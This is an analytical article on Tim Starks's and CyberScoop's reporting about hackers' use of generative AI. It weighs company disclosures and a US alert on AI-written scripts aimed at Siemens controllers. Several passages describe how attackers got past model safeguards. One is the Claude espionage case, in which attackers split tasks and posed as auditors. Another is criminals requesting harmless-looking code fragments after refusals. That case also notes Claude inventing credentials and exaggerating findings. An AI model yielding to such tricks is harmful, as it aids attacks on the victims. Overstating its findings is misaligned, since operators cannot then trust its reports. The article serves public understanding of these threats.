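# Tim Starks's reporting on hackers' use of generative AI

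## Tim Starks, CyberScoop and the question of what AI adds to hacking

Tim Starks is an American journalist and a senior reporter at CyberScoop, a US trade news site on cybersecurity. Some of his reporting covers hackers who use generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. Most of these stories are about one kind of generative AI, the large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text and code. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on LLMs. Some of the hackers are ordinary criminals, and others belong to state-backed groups, which researchers or governments link to a state.

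People in this coverage disagree about how much LLMs help hackers, though nobody seriously doubts that hackers use them. The disagreement is harder to settle than it looks from the headlines, because "AI helps hackers" can mean at least three different things.

### Career and beat

Starks grew up in Evansville, Indiana, and took his first full-time reporting job at the Evansville Press. He later ran the statehouse bureau of the merged Evansville Courier & Press and set up the New York Sun's Washington bureau, according to Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Starks for cybersecurity newsletter*. He started writing about cybersecurity in 2003 at Congressional Quarterly. He wrote POLITICO's Morning Cybersecurity newsletter from 2015 to 2020, then took his first job at CyberScoop, as a senior editor. In July 2022 he joined The Washington Post, where he wrote the Cybersecurity 202 newsletter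 until he took a buyout, according to Talking Biz News' *Starks among those departing Washington Post*. Roush (2024) announced his return to CyberScoop on 19 March 2024 in *Starks rejoins CyberScoop News as senior reporter*.

The date Starks came back affects which CyberScoop stories can be credited to him. *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models*, one of the site's earliest stories on hackers' use of generative AI, came out in mid-February 2024, about a month before his return.

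Starks mostly covers government. CyberScoop's *Tim Starks* page lists recent stories on a hack of an unclassified US intelligence system, on malware aimed at the spouses of political prisoners in Azerbaijan, and on who would be the next national cyber director, the White House's senior official for cybersecurity. Older CyberScoop headlines under his name cover executive orders, sanctions and a court ruling against the spyware company NSO Group. CyberScoop also lists his stories on staffing at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, and on the US government's wish to spread its AI security standards abroad.

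AI came into Starks's reporting on hacking largely through officials. *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026) takes its headline from a September 2026 conference, where Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said governments were "buying time" to secure their systems. Three weeks later Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and asked for closer work with industry, as *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports. Two other stories deal more directly with what attackers do. *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) covers a federal alert about AI-written scripts aimed at industrial controllers, and *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) draws on an FBI official's remarks to CyberScoop and at a conference.

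### Who wrote what

Starks's colleagues wrote much of the rest of CyberScoop's coverage. Derek B. Johnson has followed the AI companies' threat disclosures, public reports in which a company or agency describes hostile activity it has detected. *OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year* (Johnson, 2024) covered OpenAI's October 2024 disclosure. He covered the company again a year later in *OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools*. ("Threat actor" is the trade's term for a person or group that carries out or prepares cyberattacks.) Johnson also wrote the site's February 2026 story on Google's disclosure. In November, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

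Greg Otto covered a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Matt Kapko wrote about particular operations. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) describes the takedown of a service that rented out phishing tools, which trick people into giving up access to their accounts. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), published the following month, is about Vapor Panda, a China-backed group that used an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. In pentesting, or penetration testing, a security team breaks into a network with the owner's permission to find its weak points. By December, CISA and its foreign counterparts had issued guidance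 on such tools, which Otto covered in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026).

| Date | Headline | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year | Johnson |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools | Johnson, for CyberScoop |
| 19 August 2026 | AI-fueled attacks pose 'active threat' to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn | Starks |
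| 9 September 2026 | FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries, emphasizing need to focus on cyber basics, patching | Starks |
| 10 September 2026 | AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds | Otto |
| 22 September 2026 | Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud | Kapko |
| 30 October 2026 | China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool … | Kapko |
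| 24 November 2026 | UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks | Johnson |
| 1 December 2026 | AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world | Otto |

The claims in the middle column are inconsistent. The October 2025 headline uses the word "efficient". Eleven months later, a headline describes small actors running "state-level" campaigns, and by December another describes familiar attacks "speeding up". Technical progress may explain some of the difference, but the headlines also rest on different sources and make different kinds of claim.

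### Productivity gain, uplift and novel capability

In an invented example, a criminal team needs 30 minutes to write a convincing phishing email, but only 5 with an LLM, so it can write twelve an hour instead of two. This is a productivity gain, meaning that the team does what it could already do, but faster or more cheaply. It will not necessarily catch six times as many victims, since it may run short of good targets or of people to work through the replies.

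Suppose a novice who has failed to break into company networks gets into one with an LLM's help. That is uplift, meaning success at something the same attacker would probably have failed at without AI. The break-in itself can be ordinary. The novice may have used a flaw that experts have exploited for years, and a defender reading the logs afterwards might notice nothing unusual.

A novel capability is a kind of attack that no attacker was known to manage before. Neither the team nor the novice has one. The statement "hackers are not doing anything new with AI" is reassuring about novelty, but it could be true even if many more people can now carry out the old attacks.

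The value of AI's help also depends on the stage of the attack. Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, called the attack cycle, which run from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage. A better phishing email helps near the beginning, but it doesn't help the attacker find a way through the network or get the data out unnoticed once somebody has clicked. The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) breaks hacking into its constituent activities and examines whether generative AI could materially assist each phase. By September 2026 Kapko was describing a criminal service, EvilTokens, that used AI throughout the attack chain. Help at every stage makes uplift more plausible than help with emails alone, though the service's customers may benefit as much from the ready-made tools they rent as from the AI inside them.

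Whether AI gives hackers a productivity gain or uplift can depend on how the task is defined, so anyone who claims uplift should say what the task was. Kapko reported, citing the security company CrowdStrike, that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and compromised 140 in 11 days. A capable state-backed group could presumably have broken into any one of those organisations by hand, given time, so AI made that task faster. But without AI the group might well have failed to break into 140 organisations before defenders caught on, and for that task the help begins to look like uplift.

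### What would count as evidence of uplift

Uplift is defined by comparison with what the same attacker would have managed without AI. Nobody can observe the same attacker both with and without AI, so researchers compare similar attackers instead. Some use AI and some don't, with the same targets and time limit. The researchers record how many in each group succeed, how long they take and how much they spend.

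The difference between the two groups' success rates measures uplift. Time and cost show productivity gains, which can be large even when both groups succeed equally often. Participants' skill has to be measured before the test starts. If the people who choose to use AI are already better hackers, they will do better for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assigning people to the groups at random. Sorting the results by skill also helps, because the same model might greatly improve a beginner's chances and barely change an expert's.

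The group without AI should keep everything else a real attacker has, including search engines and the attack code freely available online. Otherwise researchers would credit AI with help that a web search could have given. Whatever the design, researchers can't lawfully have novices attack real companies, so they have to use practice networks, where there may be nobody watching for intruders.

Findings about what AI can do for an attacker also go out of date quickly. The Atlantic Council study was based on what people understood of models' capabilities in early 2024, so it is a weak guide to current models. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported that by August 2026 researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models, not only the most advanced ones. A useful test would therefore have to cover the models that ordinary attackers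 can afford and be repeated as those models improve.

An investigator could also compare a single group before and after it started using AI. This is more realistic than a laboratory exercise, but the results are harder to interpret because the group's targets and other tools will have changed over the same months.

### Why the comparison rarely reaches the news

Reporters work from what people publish and what people will tell them, which is enough to establish who claims what and who disputes it. In November 2026, after a week of major technology outages, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) covered a House hearing on threats to the United States. The Trump administration's witnesses blamed the pace of patching (installing fixes for software flaws) and said they had no evidence of cyberattacks. They did not specify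 that AI had found the flaws; that link came mainly from lawmakers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the incidents unrelated. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, replied that they were no coincidence. The "consensus" in the headline was therefore partial, and Starks attributes the claims clearly enough for readers to see where the agreement ended.

How much AI adds to hackers' abilities is harder to cover in this kind of reporting. In the FBI story, Starks quoted Jason Bilnoski, deputy assistant director of the bureau's cyber division, who said that AI was "taking actors to the next level" and that its use was growing exponentially. Starks cited figures from a new section of the FBI's annual report on digital crime as evidence of a measurable effect. Bilnoski also said that defences that would have stopped past attacks would stop those of the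 next 18 months, and he listed multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) among the basics.

Both of his claims can be true. If basic defences still work, the attacks are probably of a familiar kind, which is evidence against a novel capability. It is hardly evidence against uplift: a novice who can now run an old attack has gained a great deal, even if a well-defended company would have kept him out. Crime figures don't settle the matter either, because they can show how often AI turned up in reported crimes but not how many of those crimes would have succeeded without it. Starks reported that Cairncross told the same conference that AI had not created a new set of problems in finding flaws and writing code, but had brought up ones that had been latent for decades. That remark is about where the weaknesses came from, and it also leaves open how many more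 people can now exploit them.

The boldest uplift claim among these stories comes from a company, Anthropic. Otto reported its finding that AI had removed the skill advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart. One of the cases was a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. Calling this uplift would require knowing what those students could have built without the model, and being an undergraduate is a poor measure of hacking skill. A week later Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cited experts who argued that established security controls could largely contain the risks. Their argument mostly doesn't address Anthropic's claim about who can now attack, because it concerns whether defenders can cope.

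Better access to sources would solve only part of the problem, because no single source sees a whole attack. An AI company can read the requests sent to its service, but it usually can't see what people do with the answers elsewhere. A security firm called in after a breach can study the intrusion, but often has to infer from traces whether AI was involved. The FBI depends on victims coming forward. Starks (2026), in *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*, reported that Brett Leatherman, who heads the bureau's cyber division, was urging companies to report breaches by foreign states and to "share until it hurts". Attackers who tried AI without success are likely to be missing from all of these records, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Attackers whom nobody caught are missing too, which may make it look less useful. CyberScoop noted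 as early as February 2024 that the first joint disclosure by Microsoft and OpenAI probably captured only a small part of what foreign groups were trying. Hackers could also turn to open-source models, which are harder for any company to monitor.

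## What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google disclosed, and how CyberScoop reported it

Much of what the public knows about hackers' use of LLMs comes from the companies that run the models. Microsoft and OpenAI published a joint disclosure in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic later published their own. For most of two years, the companies concluded that AI made hackers faster but gave them nothing new. That assessment began to change in late 2025, though not steadily.

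### How a company links an account to a hacker

An investigation often starts with a group that the security industry already knows. In early 2024 Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them state-backed, along with the servers and online identities they used. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how the company passed what it saw on known groups' infrastructure to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its service. The link can be as ordinary as an email address. In one case from OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. The security company Proofpoint also contacted OpenAI about phishing emails that a China-linked network had sent to OpenAI's staff, as a spokesperson confirmed to CyberScoop.

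Once investigators are confident of the link, they read the account's requests, close the account and write up some of the cases. Microsoft called the groups in its 2024 report a sample. Anthropic said the cases in its September 2026 report, which Otto covered, were the most notable and novel it had found and weren't typical misuse. These reports therefore aren't surveys of how hackers use AI.

The requests are good evidence of what attackers wanted and where they got stuck, since the people typing them weren't writing for an audience. Sometimes they give away much more. MuddyWater, an Iranian state-backed group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that slip helped the company disrupt the wider campaign. (GTIG is the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team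 behind Google's disclosures.)

Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman of OpenAI wrote in October 2024 that attackers mostly used its models in an intermediate phase, after they had set up email addresses and social media accounts but before they released any malware or posts. A company watching that phase may learn who the target was without learning whether the attackers broke in. It can sometimes match a request to a campaign. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan, and Google acknowledged that the group's campaign included similar targets there. That overlap doesn't establish that the research affected the campaign.

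Attackers also spread their work over several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Nimmo said investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how an attacker uses any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

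Each company also chooses which cases to disclose and describes its own product, and outsiders can rarely check the account records. A company that wants its model to look safe has a reason to report that attackers gained little. But Microsoft and Google also sell security, which gives them a reason to make the threat look serious. Microsoft's 2024 post mentions its Copilot for Security product, and Google promoted Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws, when it announced its May 2026 findings. Some disclosures may therefore exaggerate the danger, while others may play it down.

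### 2024: five groups, then more than 20 operations

The February 2024 disclosure covered five state-backed groups. Security companies give the same group different names, so the table includes some of the alternatives.

| Microsoft's name | Other names | Country | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Fancy Bear, APT28 | Russia | Research on satellites and radar; basic scripts |
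| Emerald Sleet | Thallium, Kimsuky | North Korea | Finding experts to target; phishing text; reading up on published software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Curium, Imperial Kitten | Iran | Phishing emails; coding help; ways to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chromium, Aquatic Panda | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | Sodium, APT4 | China | Translating technical papers; research on intelligence agencies; fixing code |

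Microsoft said that the groups were using AI as "another productivity tool", and that it and OpenAI had seen no significant attacks using the models they monitored. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) was more specific, saying that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already get from public tools without AI. That is the right comparison for measuring uplift, but the finding came from earlier tests that OpenAI had run with outside security experts, and the five groups' requests were merely consistent with it. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the finding is now only of historical interest.

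CyberScoop used the productivity framing in its first sentence and reported the companies' conclusion accurately. It quoted no outside expert by name but added some analysis of its own. It noted that Fancy Bear's questions about satellites could conceivably inform attacks on satellite communications in Ukraine, whereas Microsoft had concluded only that the group was exploring a new technology. CyberScoop also pointed out that OpenAI could monitor these groups because it provided access to its models through a chatbot and a paid interface. When Salmon Typhoon asked for malicious code, the model refused. The safeguard worked, but the hackers could still have written the code themselves or asked another model.

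In the year to October 2024, OpenAI disrupted more than 20 operations and networks. Many were influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion, but some of the accounts belonged to hackers. One group, the Iranian-linked CyberAv3ngers, asked about common default passwords for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. OpenAI used the group's questions to work out which other technologies the hackers were interested in. Nimmo and Flossman wrote that they had no evidence that attackers had made "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating substantially new malware or building viral audiences.

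Johnson reported this alongside the view of an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who had called AI an "accelerant" for foreign influence and "not a revolutionary influence tool". The official had different sources from OpenAI's, so their agreement is some evidence that the assessment is right. But the official's briefing was about election propaganda, so while it supports what OpenAI said about audiences, we can learn very little from it about malware.

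### 2025: the same verdict, with more detail

Google's first large disclosure, in January 2025, was about Gemini. State-backed groups had used it mainly for common tasks such as researching targets and writing content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025). For example, Iranian hackers researched particular software flaws and translated public information about their targets, while Chinese hackers looked into US military and IT organisations, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Fortune (2025) reported that attackers were using Gemini to hack "faster and more efficiently".

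OpenAI reached a similar conclusion that October. It found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). Attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. A set of Chinese-language accounts, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, also asked ChatGPT how to do the same work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Other accounts, probably North Korean, each stuck to a single technical task. A scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write fraudulent messages, draw up schedules and assign desks.

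OpenAI said that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests, but a model can do that and still supply much of what an attacker needs. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that when ChatGPT refused to help some Russian-speaking criminals with malware, they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code instead and probably put them together elsewhere.

OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. The Washington Times repeated the figure without the "up to". The estimate compares numbers of uses, and one scammer's request can produce a message that goes to thousands of people. OpenAI can also count only the scammers it recognises. The estimate is decent evidence that many people ask ChatGPT about suspicious messages, but it can't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. Johnson attributed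 the estimate to OpenAI and quoted nobody outside the company in that story.

Microsoft executives Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy sounded more alarmed in the same month, saying that autonomous malware and AI agents were "now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly", according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. Their claim is compatible with OpenAI's, because they were describing what such tools could do across the field, while OpenAI was reporting what it had found in its own accounts.

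### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In November 2025 Google wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. This malware sends a request to an LLM while it is running and executes the code or commands that come back, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. One attraction is that antivirus software often recognises malware by fixed patterns, and code that keeps changing is harder to match.

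Google listed five malware families, and they support its claim to very different degrees. It had seen three of them in operations:

- Fruitshell carried text meant to get it past AI-based security tools, which is a different matter from using a model to attack.
- Quietvault stole developers' login credentials and used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.
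- Promptsteal asked an LLM for commands that would gather documents and system information.

Promptflux and Promptlock were experimental. Promptflux was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its code (every hour, in one version), but its author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code. Google judged that Promptflux couldn't yet compromise a victim's network or device.

Promptsteal is the strongest case. Google attributed it to APT28, the Russian group that the 2024 disclosure had described asking about satellites and basic scripts, and said the group had used it against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The malware used the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to query a version of Qwen, a Chinese model that is free to download. Investigators learned of these queries from the malware, because neither ChatGPT's nor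 Gemini's account records would have shown them.

Promptsteal used a new method to commit an ordinary theft. It requested simple commands to copy files and list a computer's details, which APT28 could surely have written in advance. The case therefore doesn't show a novel capability in any strong sense, and it isn't good evidence of uplift, since APT28 had been stealing documents for years.

A less striking case in the same report may matter more. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini to help it work on cloud systems and other technology that its members didn't know well. Google classed this as productivity rather than novel capability. But if the hackers would have failed without that help, it was uplift, which neither of Google's categories covers.

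### Anthropic's report of a largely automated campaign

That same month Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign. Anthropic staff, including Logan Graham, who led the red team that tests its models by attacking them, estimated that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the attack chain. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only Claude usage, so it was guessing when it said the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models too.

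Johnson's CyberScoop story, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, is the most useful of the site's stories on these disclosures because he asked how the operation worked. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, explained it to him. The hackers first built a software framework to direct Claude and connect it to existing hacking tools. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks and pretending to carry out a legitimate security audit. An operator then entered a target and clicked a button. Claude looked for the target's systems and reported back, and a person reviewed the results before Claude tested the systems for weaknesses. Anthropic's diagram of the attack had at least four such points where a human checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more. The checks were necessary because Claude sometimes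 invented credentials or exaggerated its findings.

Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. For a state-backed group that could have hired ten hackers, that was a very large productivity gain. He also said that humans built the framework, which was the hardest part. So although 80 to 90% of the attack chain ran automatically, the remaining 10 to 20% may have needed most of the skill.

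Anthropic also claimed that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that. Graham himself told a House hearing in December that the attackers had made a "highly resourced, sophisticated effort" to get around the safeguards. Once such a framework exists, someone else could copy or sell it, and novices might then gain a lot, but the campaign didn't test that.

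Johnson covered the criticism at length. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check their own networks. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Her objection is more serious, because indicators of compromise would help confirm that the attack happened but wouldn't show how much Claude had added to it.

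Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American model when the model's owner was likely to catch the group. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. This is speculation, and they may have just preferred the better model.

The number of victims is another weak point. Johnson wrote in his first story that Anthropic claimed the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. In his CyberScoop account of the hearing, *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, he wrote that the campaign had "targeted" more than 30. That is a much smaller claim, since many targets may have kept the hackers out.

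At the hearing, lawmakers asked why Anthropic had needed two weeks to identify the attackers. Graham called for faster safety testing of models and a ban on selling high-performance chips to China, which shows that AI companies use these cases to argue for policies. Johnson also spoke to Andy Piazza of Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Piazza said that AI was reducing the technical skill attackers needed without producing novel kinds of attack. Much LLM-written malware drew on exploits that were already public, so ordinary monitoring tools could detect it. This comes close to saying that AI provided uplift but no novel capability, which is a clearer answer than most of the companies had given.

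### 2026: Google's two reports

Google's next report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was published in February and was less alarming than its November one. It again described "productivity gains", this time in research on targets, deceptive messages and malware development. Johnson covered it in CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*. A North Korean group had used Gemini for technical support several days a week, and an Iranian group had used it to improve its research on victims. Google had found no state-backed group using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack, the way the Chinese hackers had used Claude.

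John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Johnson that countries were still working out where AI helped more than it hindered. He expected smaller criminal groups to benefit more than states on average. Some spies care more about staying hidden than about speed, and an AI agent working quickly through a network can be easy to detect. Criminals who want money quickly have less reason to worry about that. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and Google's evidence was mostly about state-backed groups.

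Johnson ended by citing the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that open-source models were catching up with the leading ones within four to eight months. If that holds, attackers who switch to open-source models to avoid monitoring will be using models only a few months behind the leading ones.

In May 2026 Google reported that it had for the first time identified a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit targets a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let an attacker bypass two-factor authentication on a popular web-based administration tool. Google didn't think Gemini was involved, and it inferred AI's role from the exploit's code rather than from account activity. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score.

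CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* was more definite than Google in some ways and less in others. Google said only that it "may have prevented" the exploit's use. CyberScoop called the episode an averted disaster and left out that an attacker would also have needed a valid username and password. But CyberScoop also reported that Google had yet to determine whether AI had found the flaw as well as written the exploit, while Google expressed "high confidence" in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that AI had supported both.

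CyberScoop's caution seems right. The notes and the invented score are strong signs that an LLM wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the exploit. Google also argued that the flaw was the kind of logic error that LLMs are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss, which makes AI discovery more likely but doesn't prove it. Criminals were exploiting zero-days long before LLMs, and Hultquist said that this group had a strong record of mass exploitation, so the case doesn't show that AI let beginners do experts' work. He called the exploit "probably the tip of the iceberg" and was more worried about what would follow.

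Other findings in the May report came closer to showing uplift. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits, and Google said that managing the resulting arsenal would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology firm for weaknesses with little human supervision. Google also found attackers getting anonymous premium access to models through intermediaries and automated sign-ups, which will make it harder to link accounts to known groups.

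OpenAI raised its assessments too, at least for propaganda. In October 2026 it reported, for the first time, influence campaigns that it considered high-impact, rating a Russian operation 4 and an Iranian one 5 on a six-point scale (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A month later Google reported that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up real intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

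## Starks's report on AI-written scripts aimed at industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens PLCs, which run machinery in factories, water plants and many other places. Such attacks could do physical damage, whereas most of the cases that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google disclosed involved espionage, fraud or propaganda. Starks covered the warning the same day and added a reply from Siemens the next day.

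### What the agencies warned about

A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, such as a gauge in a water tank, checks the readings against a stored program and switches a pump on or off. Someone who can change the program, or the numbers it works with, can make the pump run when it shouldn't. Keeping a PLC off the internet makes it much harder to reach. But contractors sometimes have remote access, and an owner may not realise that this has left a controller open to outsiders.

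The National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency issued the alert, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026). They listed critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors.

The agencies used "active threat" to mean that hackers were already at work, not that plants had stopped running. The hackers were searching the internet for poorly protected controllers, reading and writing data on them, and refining their scripts against particular controller models. The agencies thought this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University also described the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with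 no confirmed destructive attacks.

The agencies drew special attention to the scripts, writing that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working ones for attacks on industrial systems. Saving time makes hackers more productive, but reducing the expertise required could also let them carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before. The agencies made both claims about AI in general and gave no figures for these hackers. They also didn't explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts.

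### How the story compares with the alert

Starks reported the sectors, the scripts and the claim about skill accurately, and he wrote only that the attacks "could" disrupt industrial processes. However, he called the activity "attacks" and left out the agencies' phrase "reconnaissance and capability development". The word isn't wrong, since security specialists would count breaking into a controller as an attack even if the machinery kept running. But someone who read only the headline might think hackers had already interrupted water supplies, and nothing in the alert supports that.

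The subheading is more misleading. It describes the hackers as taking aim at Siemens controllers "in what could be a first", but Siemens controllers had been targets before. TechRadar reported that CISA had warned of active attacks on PLCs from Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric shortly before a July attack on water systems in Minnesota. The possible first was narrower. Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, had written on LinkedIn that this was the first CISA advisory he had seen about AI scripts aimed at operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes.

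Almost two years before this first warning, OpenAI disclosed that the Iranian-linked CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for programmable logic controllers, so the attempt that prompted the warning may not have been the first.

### What the people in the story could add

Brian Proctor, chief executive of Frenos, which tests the security of industrial systems, told Starks by email that the exposure wasn't specific to one brand. Hackers who map a controller's data can learn how a plant normally behaves and which changes its operators wouldn't notice. Proctor sells services to worried plant owners, but the agencies had made a similar point at the top of their alert, saying that hackers were also targeting other makes of PLC and urging all owners to act. Starks could have cited the alert, which would have been stronger evidence than a vendor's email.

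Siemens said that the alert described no new vulnerabilities, only "new techniques to exploit potential misconfigurations". This description is slightly more favorable to Siemens than the alert, in which the agencies also mentioned serious known flaws in the controllers themselves. But Siemens and the agencies agreed on the main point, that the hackers were relying on old weaknesses.

Siemens also said it had seen no increase in attacks. If AI has made these attacks much easier, there should be more of them, so this is some evidence against a large effect. The evidence is weak because Siemens doesn't run its customers' plants and might never hear about an intruder who only read data. The agencies were also describing preparations, which might not have led to many incidents yet.

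Garcia also noticed that the alert recommended traditional defences rather than AI. The agencies told owners to take PLCs off the internet, install updates, tighten access and watch for unusual activity. This advice is sensible because attackers need access to a controller to run a script on it, whether a person or an AI wrote the script. The advice also fits the view that AI had given these hackers no novel capability, but it doesn't show whether they had gained uplift.

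Garcia, Proctor and Siemens help establish what was new about the threat, but none of them addressed whether AI had reduced the skill and time attackers needed. Starks attributed that claim to the agencies and quoted it at length. Testing it would require a comparison with attackers who wrote such scripts without AI, which neither the alert nor the story includes. Both also omit how many facilities the hackers reached and how often the scripts worked. The agencies may have had good reasons not to name victims, but they could have given a total without identifying anyone.

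The alert doesn't name a culprit. Starks noted that the United States was at war with Iran and that the government had blamed Iran for a recent campaign against water systems, but that the agencies hadn't mentioned this in the alert. He asked the NSA who was responsible and got no immediate answer. According to TechRadar, the July attack affected 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed signs of Iranian involvement. That doesn't establish who was behind the scripts, so Starks was right not to guess.

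Not knowing who the hackers were also makes the claim about skill harder to judge. If they were an experienced state-backed group, AI probably saved them time on something they could already do. If they were new to industrial systems, it may have let them do something they couldn't have done otherwise.

### Whether skill still matters

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied records of hackers' work with AI coding tools that the hackers had accidentally exposed online. Such logs are valuable evidence because they include failures, which investigators of successful breaches rarely see.

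Many attempts failed. One hacker who knew little about programming got a model to write software for flooding targets with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. But the hacker relied on the model whenever something broke. A junior-to-intermediate security tester, some of whose work may have been legitimate, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. Another hacker, whom Talos rated somewhat better at running intrusions than at writing software, used AI to turn public research on a flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files held data from 54 targets, or about 0.6%.

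By contrast, the most capable toolkit in the study could carry out an intrusion without human help, from researching the target to gaining lasting access. Talos found that the toolkit's operators had broken into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos concluded that a hacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps.

I think this is probably right, but the study can't measure the effect.

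The researchers inferred skill partly from the same logs they used to judge results, so a hacker whose project failed was more likely to look unskilled. Careful hackers are also less likely to leave logs behind.

In one case, a Turkish-speaking hacker ran a cryptocurrency-mining operation with up to 582 hijacked machines connected at once. There were AI tools throughout the hacker's servers, but the conversations that Talos recovered didn't connect them to the mining software. Without those conversations, an investigator could easily have credited AI with the whole operation, which is one reason to ask how the US agencies identified the PLC scripts as AI's work.

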